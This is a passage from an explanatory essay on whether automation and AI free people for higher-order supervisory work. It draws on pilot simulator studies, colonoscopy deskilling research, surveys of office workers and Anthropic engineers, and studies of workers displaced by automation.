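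The first supervisors of automated plants had run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that these plants depended on skills later generations could not be expected to have. The same could happen in an office where AI prepares the accounts, because someone hired straight into checking them would lack the years of practice of an accountant who used to prepare them.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and cases from industry but did not test the argument as a whole. Much of the later evidence comes from flight simulators.

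### Asking pilots what they are thinking

People who introduced automation to the cockpit hoped it would let pilots look up from their instruments and think ahead. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in flight*, tested this by asking pilots what they were thinking about as they flew. Eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator towards Kennedy Airport in New York. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them to classify their current thought as about the task at hand, something higher-level about the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated (such as dinner). Each pilot answered eight times, which gave 144 answers.

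The pilots had to pass two points on the route at assigned altitudes, and they could choose between two levels of automation. The computer steered the aircraft along the route at both levels. At the higher level it also calculated when to start descending, while at the lower level the pilots did that themselves. This calculation is routine cognition in the strict sense. For example, descending from 39,000 to 16,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes 11.5 minutes. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 57.5 nautical miles in that time, so it has to start descending at least that far from the point.

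| Situation when asked | Answers | Task at hand | Higher-level thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing the assigned altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting it | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the task at hand, nearly twice as often about the wider flight, and no more often about unrelated things. This is more direct evidence that people use freed attention for higher-order thinking than any in the research on calculators, GPS or search engines. The pilots had no instructions about how to use their spare attention, beyond being asked to fly as they normally would.

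The comparison is weaker than the percentages make it look. Only 24 answers came from the lower level, and seven out of 24 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent. The pilots also chose the level themselves. They may prefer the lower one when they expect air traffic control to change its instructions or the wind to shift, and either expectation would keep their minds on the task at hand whatever the computer was doing.

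The category of "higher-level" thought was also broad. The examples Casner and Schooler gave pilots included wondering which landing approach they might later receive, which is planning, and thinking about what they might need to enter into the flight computer. The researchers acknowledge that many of these thoughts may have concerned the struggle to make the automation do what the pilot wanted. If so, some of the freed attention went into operating the automation.

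Unrelated thoughts made up 21 per cent of answers when pilots were meeting their targets and 7 per cent when they were missing them. The figure was 25 per cent when neither pilot was operating the automation and 2 per cent when one was. Higher-level thoughts were not reliably more common on successful flights. So when things went well and the task required less attention, pilots gave some of their spare attention to matters unrelated to the flight.

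A pilot who thinks about a holiday at a quiet moment may do no harm, and Casner and Schooler cite research linking mind wandering to creative problem solving and to planning one's own life. But that pilot is not using the freed attention for the work. Pilots' minds would probably wander more on a long ocean crossing, since these flights were short and busy and the pilots knew that researchers were assessing them.

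### When researchers set the level of automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) told 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, which systems to use instead of letting them choose. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 20.0 per cent of their answers when flying on autopilot, 11.7 per cent when they moved the controls by hand but followed steering cues from the computer, and 6.9 per cent when they flew by hand without those cues.

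This result and the earlier finding that unrelated thoughts did not increase with automation could both be true, because the experiments made different comparisons. The earlier one compared two fairly high levels of automation, while this one compared autopilot with flying by hand. A pilot's mind may be about as free to wander at either of those levels, and much less free during manual flight.

The assigned comparison is also flawed, because some of the difference may come from the phase of flight. Pilots used the autopilot only while arriving in the airport's area, but they flew by hand both then and during the busier final approach and abandoned landing. Casner and colleagues did not report how often these pilots thought ahead, so the study shows that some freed attention went to things other than the flight, but not how much of the rest went into planning.

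### Hands remember better than heads

The study's main purpose was to find out which skills had lasted. The pilots could still fly the aircraft. In the arrival phase, they went off course only once in 48 attempts without computer guidance. They missed more assigned speeds and altitudes by hand than on autopilot, but in that phase the differences could be due to chance. Manual control suffered most during the abandoned landing, when pilots in one of the hand-flown conditions missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

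Keeping track of the flight was harder. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer and its moving map and had the 16 pilots navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned in training. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots remembered how to use the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

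The researchers also introduced instrument faults and, without telling the pilots, switched off the system that normally warns of them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall | 94% |

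Condition 4 requires that people be able to tell when the tool is wrong. Nearly all of these pilots could, but most still followed the faulty altimeter and strayed from their altitude. A supervisor also has to know what to check next and what to do in the meantime.

This pattern counts against the claim that machines take the routine work and leave people better at the rest. Pilots kept their physical skills, which practice had made almost automatic. They were weak at planning, keeping track and diagnosis, which are much closer to higher-order thinking. An autopilot takes over the steering, and the flight computer and its warning system also take over much of the thinking.

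The study cannot show by itself that automation caused the weakness, because Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots had navigated earlier in their careers and no comparison group that had flown without flight computers. But an older experiment found that disuse can produce the same pattern. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The trainees' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated.

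People who supervise machines may lose less skill if they keep their attention on the task. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the skill if they follow along while the computer navigates and lose it if they let their minds drift. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The thoughts were also from the same day as the errors, so they may be a poor measure of a pilot's habits over the years. A less conscientious pilot might daydream more and navigate worse without one causing the other.

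### Watching while someone else works

In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so occupied with a burnt-out indicator bulb that they did not notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by giving one of the two pilots the formal job of monitoring. Yet in 2013 another crew, with four pilots in the cockpit, let their speed fall too low on the approach to San Francisco and crashed, even though the speed was displayed in front of them.

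In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) examined how well pilots monitor, using the same 16 pilots and simulator sessions as the study of manual skills. During the descent, the monitoring pilot had to call out when the aircraft reached each assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, about a quarter. They made 82 per cent of callouts when they had nothing else to do, but only 42 per cent when they were talking or operating equipment.

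The pilots' attention came and went rather than declining over time, though the flights lasted only about a quarter of an hour, which is shorter than Bainbridge's half-hour limit. When asked what they were thinking about, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight just over a third of the time. In the final approach, they did most of their mind wandering in the gaps between assigned altitudes and missed little because of it. During the arrival, the altitudes followed one another without a break, but the pilots' minds still wandered. In that phase they made 68 per cent of the callouts that came just before an unrelated thought, compared with 91 per cent of those just before a thought about the flight.

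Pilots' minds seem to wander more when their role is to monitor. When the aircraft was on its highest level of automation, both pilots were mostly watching a computer fly. Yet the same pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21 per cent of the time when they were in charge of the flight and 41 per cent of the time when they were monitoring. The rate for monitoring pilots was similar whether their colleague was using full automation (37 per cent) or flying by hand (33 per cent). Casner and Schooler suggest that being the monitor makes people feel less involved. If so, a better machine will not solve the problem, because it comes from watching someone or something else work.

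In the pattern-copying experiments, people used their spare capacity to learn once they knew a test was coming. These pilots still missed a quarter of what they had to notice, even though they knew exactly what it was and had an experimenter sitting behind them. A clear goal may be enough for a task that lasts seconds but not for one that is mostly waiting.

### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

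AI has brought a milder version of the supervisor's position into medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor steers the camera. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

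*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it. This fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

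The simplest objection is that something else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

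There are other reasons for caution. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before the software arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which often happens when an unusually good period ends.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. To rule out other causes of drift, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes rapid deskilling unlikely. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Two experiments they cite fit that idea. Doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and people reading breast X-rays detected less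 when they expected computer support. A lapse of attention could be reversed much faster than a loss of skill.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading, in which doctors who can rely on software to spot polyps may turn their attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and it applies to medicine the claim that offloading frees people for higher-order thinking. Budzyń and colleagues measured neither activity, so their results cannot support this idea. In their reply, they describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials.

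Other research found no loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that it covered a single centre and that some of its researchers had helped develop the software.

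*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

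| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but their apparent gain afterwards disappears after allowing for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven had below-average rates at the start and did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure and leaves the result for beginners uncertain. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in the Polish study. The two studies counted different things, but a fall as large as the Polish estimate is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian data.

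The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have come to rely on the software, in which case losing it would probably have little effect on their detection. So far, only one study suggests that AI weakens experienced doctors' detection, and its result has a serious alternative explanation. Two other studies found no such effect.

### Do people improve the work they check?

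The promised supervisory jobs assume that a person who reviews a machine's output makes it better. Whether that is true depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many correct answers the reviewer spoils. If *a* is the share of answers the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer puts right, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer changes for the worse, then reviewing helps only when

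(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*.

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a reviewer corrects half of the ten errors but makes 6 per cent of the correct answers wrong. The review gains five answers and loses 5.4, so the results would have been slightly better without it. If the AI gets 99 answers right, a reviewer who catches half of its errors must spoil no more than about one correct answer in 200 to avoid doing harm. As machines improve, reviewers therefore have to become more discerning, but they see fewer errors to learn from.

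Experiments support Bainbridge's objection to some extent. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports the meta-analysis of 106 experiments whose inconsistent results Margondai and colleagues warn about. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.23. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something gave better results.

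Because of that inconsistency and the age of most of the AI systems, the average is not enough to decide any particular case. But the finding about relative ability is a problem for the promise of supervisory work, because AI will outperform people at a growing number of tasks. People who check its work would then add value mainly where they have information it lacks, such as what a client wants.

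In colonoscopy, a person and a machine can complement each other, since the doctor has to bring the polyp into view before the software can mark it. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that doctors at every skill level found more adenomas with AI, in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. This disagrees with the Norwegian result for experienced doctors, though the American study was far larger and could detect smaller gains.

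Checking a machine's work also takes effort, which reduces the capacity that automation was supposed to free. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's advice added to their work.

### Keeping supervisors in practice

Bainbridge's main remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. An employer who found that laughable, she wrote, would have to provide practice on a simulator. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to recover. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use a method and pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

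The cockpit study suggests that what people practise matters as much as how often. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but they usually left the computer's steering cues on. None of them practised navigating without the flight computer, although that skill fades sooner than hand flying. Rehearsing specific emergencies may not be enough either, since pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline handled the faults no better than the others. Bainbridge had recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, because people cannot rehearse faults that no one has foreseen.

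Another approach is to give supervisors more to do while the machine works, as when pilots using GPS pointed out features along their route. Casner and Schooler propose systems that "check in" with pilots by setting them small challenges when all is going well. Faking failures to keep people alert is riskier. Bainbridge warned that this would make operators stop trusting the system.

For medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. The Polish doctors already did something similar, performing 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, ordinary work without the tool was not enough to prevent it, and doctors may also need feedback on what they missed. Practising without AI on real patients also means worse care for them if they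 would have been better off with it. Simulation avoids that problem but takes up working time. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to record detection rates with and without AI separately, since a combined figure could stay level while doctors' unaided performance declined.

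## What workers do with the time AI saves

Casner and Schooler asked pilots every two minutes what was on their minds. Studies of office workers who use AI have no such record of thoughts, so the evidence on whether these workers use the time they save for higher-order thinking is less direct. Researchers have asked workers where their saved time went, collected data from the software they use, and looked up their pay and hours in official registers. Workers can describe thinking that no software records, but they may misjudge how much time they saved. Software data measure hours and actions better, but they don't show how hard someone was thinking. Pay gives some idea of whether employers value the changed work more highly, though it may take years to adjust.

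### Where Danish workers say the time goes

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT. They worked in 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching, office clerical work and software development, chosen because chatbots could save time on at least one task in each. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average saving at 3 per cent, or about 70 minutes in a 40-hour week. But where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it, 19 per cent of workers reported saving over an hour a day.

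Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they spent saved time on other tasks in their job. About 30 per cent spent more time on the task that AI had speeded up, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure; some people did more than one of these. The 85 per cent figure doesn't show how many people did more higher-order thinking, because "other tasks" covers an accountant who uses time saved on emails to enter invoices as well as one who uses it to advise a client.

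About 8 per cent of users reported taking on entirely new tasks because of chatbots when their employer had done nothing to promote the tools, compared with about 17 per cent when the employer had promoted them. Of the new tasks related to AI, 42 per cent involved generating content, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy. Checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35 per cent, and 26 per cent involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing a policy on its use.

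Humlum and Vestergaard see the reviewing and compliance work as a shift towards supervisory roles, but the shift is small so far. If 17 per cent of users had one new task each and about a third of those tasks were oversight, around 6 per cent of users would have gained oversight work. Some of it is also hard to describe as a move to higher-level work. Many teachers reported that their new task was detecting homework written by AI, and 10 per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot at work still had extra work because of chatbots. These teachers are checking AI output without having saved any time by using AI themselves.

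### Email, meetings and code

Dillon and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran a six-month experiment that did not rely on workers' estimates. They randomly chose which of 7,137 workers at 66 firms would get an AI tool inside the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the experiment, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

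The tool therefore saved time, but there is no sign that workers switched to a different kind of work. Some of the saved time seems to have gone into free evenings, which is good for the workers but doesn't put the time back into work. Two hours a week could also be too little to detect when spread over a dozen tasks. Workers may also think harder about a plan without spending longer on it.

Another possible reason is that the researchers gave the tool to individuals. A worker who answers email faster still has the same duties, meetings and manager. The Danish results fit this explanation, since new tasks were about twice as common where the employer had promoted AI. But employers who promote AI may also differ in other ways.

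Software developers who run their own projects have more say over what they do. In June 2022, the code-hosting site GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. Copilot was free for people who maintained highly ranked open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and improve. GitHub kept the ranking secret, so maintainers just above and just below the cut-off should have been alike in other respects. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares these two groups.

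When maintainers got free access to Copilot, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of their recorded activity, and project management fell by 10 points. Project management included answering questions and bug reports, planning, and reviewing other people's code. The maintainers shifted from supervising people towards producing more code, although the time saved on coding was supposed to go into supervision. Their collaboration with peers also fell by nearly 80 per cent, according to Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*.

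That isn't necessarily a loss of higher-order thinking. Designing a program takes planning and judgement, while sorting through support requests can be routine. Maintainers had told earlier researchers that they would rather code than manage. Frank Nagle, who co-wrote the study, told Eastwood that AI let people do more of what they wanted to do and less of what they had to. If so, people who control their own time may spend the time they save on work they enjoy, which for many of them won't be supervising.

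The direction of the change is more believable than its size. Near the cut-off, free access raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot from about 10 to about 16 per cent, and project management made up about 40 per cent of recorded activity. Even if that entire 16 per cent had stopped managing projects, the average would have fallen by only about 6 points, unless they had previously done far more managing than other maintainers. Colleagues on the same projects may also have had free access and raised fewer problems, which would make the effect larger. The shares of activity are based on the number of actions on GitHub, such as submitting code or closing a bug report, and not on the time each action took, which can range from a minute to a day.

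This evidence is early, covering July 2022 to July 2024, and the effects weakened after the first year. That version of Copilot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3 series, completed code that a person had started, whereas AI agents can now carry out a whole task. Kewenig and colleagues argue that the Copilot study found a move from joint work to solo work, and that labour is divided differently when a model produces the entire piece of work, with people specifying what they want, then selecting, combining and evaluating what they get. Programmers have taken to agents quickly. The AI company Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

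### Pay and hours

Workers who move into more valuable work might eventually earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly payroll records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. By December 2024, using chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The result was the same for daily users and for workers who had taken on new AI-related tasks.

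With average savings of only 3 per cent, employers had little to pass on. Recorded hours may also miss changes within the working day, because someone whose job gets harder may still work the same eight hours. Even where Danish employers had not promoted chatbots, 12 per cent of users said the tools had created new workloads, and for about 5 per cent this meant more of the same tasks. But Dillon and colleagues found that people worked less in the evenings, which suggests that AI doesn't always intensify work. The effect probably depends on both the tool and the employer's demands.

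In the payroll data, chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's launch, and those who did tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people enter new fields by giving them expertise they would otherwise lack.

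But people often change occupation for better pay, so the movers' earnings would probably have grown faster than those of workers in general even without AI. The shift was also strongest into IT support and clerical work, which are not supervisory roles. There were too few moves to raise chatbot users' average earnings.

### From producing to checking

None of these records measures whether people think harder about the work that remains. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 real examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had changed the effort that six kinds of thinking required. Their answers are their own impressions, since nobody tested their reasoning or saw the finished work.

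Participants said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of the examples. The table shows how they thought AI had changed the effort required for each kind of thinking, excluding examples where that kind did not apply.

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
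| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Lee and colleagues concluded from participants' written explanations that effort shifts from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into the work, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. A nurse, for example, had ChatGPT write a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and then checked it against her hospital's guidelines.

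The ratings only partly support the idea that people reinvest the saved effort in judgement. Evaluation was the activity most likely to take more effort with AI, but even for evaluation, reports of less effort were more than three times as common as reports of more. People also reported less effort for analysis and for combining ideas, which are also higher-order thinking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that "less effort" could mean that AI supported people's thinking, that people handed the thinking over to AI, or that they did less of it.

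Most of the critical thinking that workers described was checking the AI's output. When they explained how they had thought critically, 125 of the 319 mentioned testing the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran without errors, and 114 mentioned comparing it with other sources. Only six mentioned working out their goals before they began, though more may have done so without mentioning it.

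Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds that a person reported thinking critically. If 60 per cent of people at one level of confidence did so, about 43 per cent would at the next level up. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with about 30 per cent higher odds. This resembles the calculator experiments, in which students with better numeracy noticed more of the false answers.

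The link with confidence may partly reflect sensible choices, because people tend to trust AI with simple tasks that need little thought. Fifty-five participants said they had not thought critically because the task was trivial. But forty-four said they lacked the time. One of them, a sales representative who risked losing the job by missing a daily quota, used AI to save time, but that time went toward meeting the quota and left little for considering the AI's output. Fifty-eight participants had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough.

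### Engineers who direct AI

The best example of workers moving to higher-order work comes from software engineers at the companies that make AI. In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026), published in June, describes the engineers' role as choosing the work, reviewing the changes and deciding what goes into the product. This is close to the division of labour Licklider imagined, and the engineers still have their jobs.

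In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. Many kept high-level design for themselves and handed over tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring. Engineers described shifting towards higher-level work managing AI systems, and some welcomed the chance to think more broadly.

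They also said that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. This supports Licklider's observation that people choose problems largely by how much clerical work they involve. One researcher, for example, used AI to ask more questions by running many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches to a problem. But the extra work also included documentation, nice-to-have dashboards, and small repairs that people had been putting off, so only part of it required harder thinking.

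Anthropic could not tell how its employees used the time they saved with Claude. They might have spent it on more engineering, other duties, reviewing Claude's output or life outside work. For most kinds of task, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up or understand code they hadn't written. These estimates come from enthusiastic early users who work for the company that sells Claude, and Anthropic cites research in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped up their work.

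Code output has since risen much further, but it is a poor measure of what people achieve. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that output had risen about fourfold. By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the securities filing.

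An increase of that size makes review difficult. Suppose an engineer produced 100 lines a day in 2024 and is now responsible for 4,500. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would allow about six seconds a line and leave no time to decide what to build. Engineers can run automatic tests, have another AI review the code, or read only the riskiest parts. These are all reasonable options, but with them a person no longer checks most of the work directly. Bainbridge raised the same problem about operators who could not follow a computer's decisions as fast as it made them.

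### Keeping the skill to review

Reviewing well also takes experience that the engineers may now get less of. A security engineer told Anthropic that Claude had once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. Seeing the danger took judgement from years of engineering. Some of the staff worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code, and one said that producing output so easily makes it harder to take the time to learn.

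These are worries rather than measured losses, but they are consistent with Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which engineers who learned a new tool with AI did worst on questions about finding errors. Kewenig and colleagues also cite a study of a high-stakes workplace where early gains from AI hid a decline in expert judgement that became apparent only later. If the same happened to software engineers, their rising output would not reveal it.

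Future reviewers may have fewer chances to learn from current ones. Some of Anthropic's staff said that people now ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and a more experienced employee noticed that junior staff came with questions less often. But a senior engineer thought the tools made junior engineers more productive and bolder in the projects they took on. Engineers also reported doing competent work in areas they would once have avoided. The study did not test whether they could judge that work without Claude.

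The work people keep for themselves is also changing. In the six months to August 2025, design and planning rose from 1 to 10 per cent of Anthropic staff's Claude Code tasks, and interviewees called the limits of what they would delegate a "moving target". A year later, the company said Claude was doing a quarter of the work of building its next models, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

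These engineers moved from writing code to directing it, as the claim predicts. But the company is now automating some of the directing too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the securities filing, describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would improve AI. One engineer in the staff study was optimistic about the short term but expected AI to "end up doing everything" in the long term.

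## Where workers displaced by automation have gone

Anthropic's engineers kept their jobs while their work changed, so their experience is little evidence of what happens to people whose jobs disappear. Head counts can also mislead, because they don't track individual workers. Suppose an insurer employs 20 clerks to process claims and 5 analysts to decide which risks to cover, and ten years later it employs 5 clerks and 20 analysts. Those totals could mean that 15 clerks became analysts. They could also mean that all 15 retired or took worse jobs elsewhere, and the insurer hired 15 graduates as analysts.

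An occupation can also shrink without displacing many people. In *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (2014), Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues found that middle-wage routine jobs were becoming rarer because fewer people were entering them, not because more people were leaving. Studies of displaced workers don't include the people who miss out on these jobs, because they never held them.

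### Who left routine work, and for what

Economists usually divide routine jobs into office work, such as bookkeeping, and manual work, such as assembling parts. People who leave these jobs can move up into professional and managerial work, or into manual jobs that are harder to automate but often pay less, such as cleaning and care.

Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, studied these moves using a long-running American survey that repeatedly interviews the same families. Where workers went depended strongly on their ability. The more able tended to move up and the less able into the manual jobs. Cortes inferred ability from how much people earned compared with others in the same kind of work, so his measure includes anything employers pay extra for, such as experience and reliability.

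Staying in a routine job also carried risk, as the extra pay that these jobs had offered fell significantly. In a later review, *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (2019), Cortes reports that men who stayed in routine jobs had slower long-run wage growth than men who left, including those who moved to lower-skill manual work.

Wage growth among people who leave routine work is encouraging for those who can find another job, but it is weak evidence about what happens to displaced workers. A clerk who leaves for a better offer and a clerk who loses the job to new software both count as leaving routine work, and the first is likely to do better. Wage growth figures also exclude anyone who never worked again.

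The best historical evidence that displaced workers move up comes from office staff. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues found in 2014 that workers in routine office jobs, who tended to be educated women, were benefiting from the decline of those jobs by moving into higher-level occupations. These workers are also the closest match to the people whose tasks AI is now taking over.

Two groups did worse: men with little education and women with an intermediate level. They account for most of the decline in routine employment. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2017), in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that they also account for a substantial part of the growth in the number of people without work and in low-wage manual jobs. The paper's economic model attributes only a relatively small portion of these changes to automation alone, so automation was probably not the main reason these groups fell behind.

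The findings about women are compatible because one concerns people who already had routine office jobs, and the other compares what similar groups did at different times. A woman who became a clerk in 1980 might have risen to office manager, while a woman with the same schooling 25 years later might never have become a clerk.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In the early 1900s, operating a telephone switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the American network. Cities changed over at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare places that had lost these jobs with places that still had them.

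The loss of these jobs did not reduce overall employment among young women who reached working age after the change. Growth in middle-skill clerical jobs and lower-skill service jobs, some of it in new kinds of work, made up for the loss. Judged only by the number of young women in work, the city appeared to have adjusted well.

The women who were operators when the switches arrived had a different experience. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to find the same women in the census ten years later. According to Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, the researchers compared operators in automated cities with working women of the same age and background in the same neighbourhood, then did the same for operators in cities without automation. Operators who lost their jobs to the switches were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying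 occupation.

The average effects were modest, partly because many women at the time stopped working when they married and had children, whether or not their exchange had been automated. But operating a switchboard was one of the few jobs that could become a career for a woman, so losing it could set back those who had wanted to stay.

This is strong evidence that a local economy can replace lost jobs without the displaced workers getting the new ones. It is weaker evidence about what will happen to today's office workers, because women in the 1920s and 1930s had far fewer occupations open to them.

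### Small average losses in Sweden

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. They used employment forecasts to identify declines that workers could not have anticipated, and compared workers with similar characteristics, including cognitive skills. Simply comparing people in shrinking occupations with everyone else would be misleading, because people may avoid occupations they expect to decline, and those who remain may differ from other workers.

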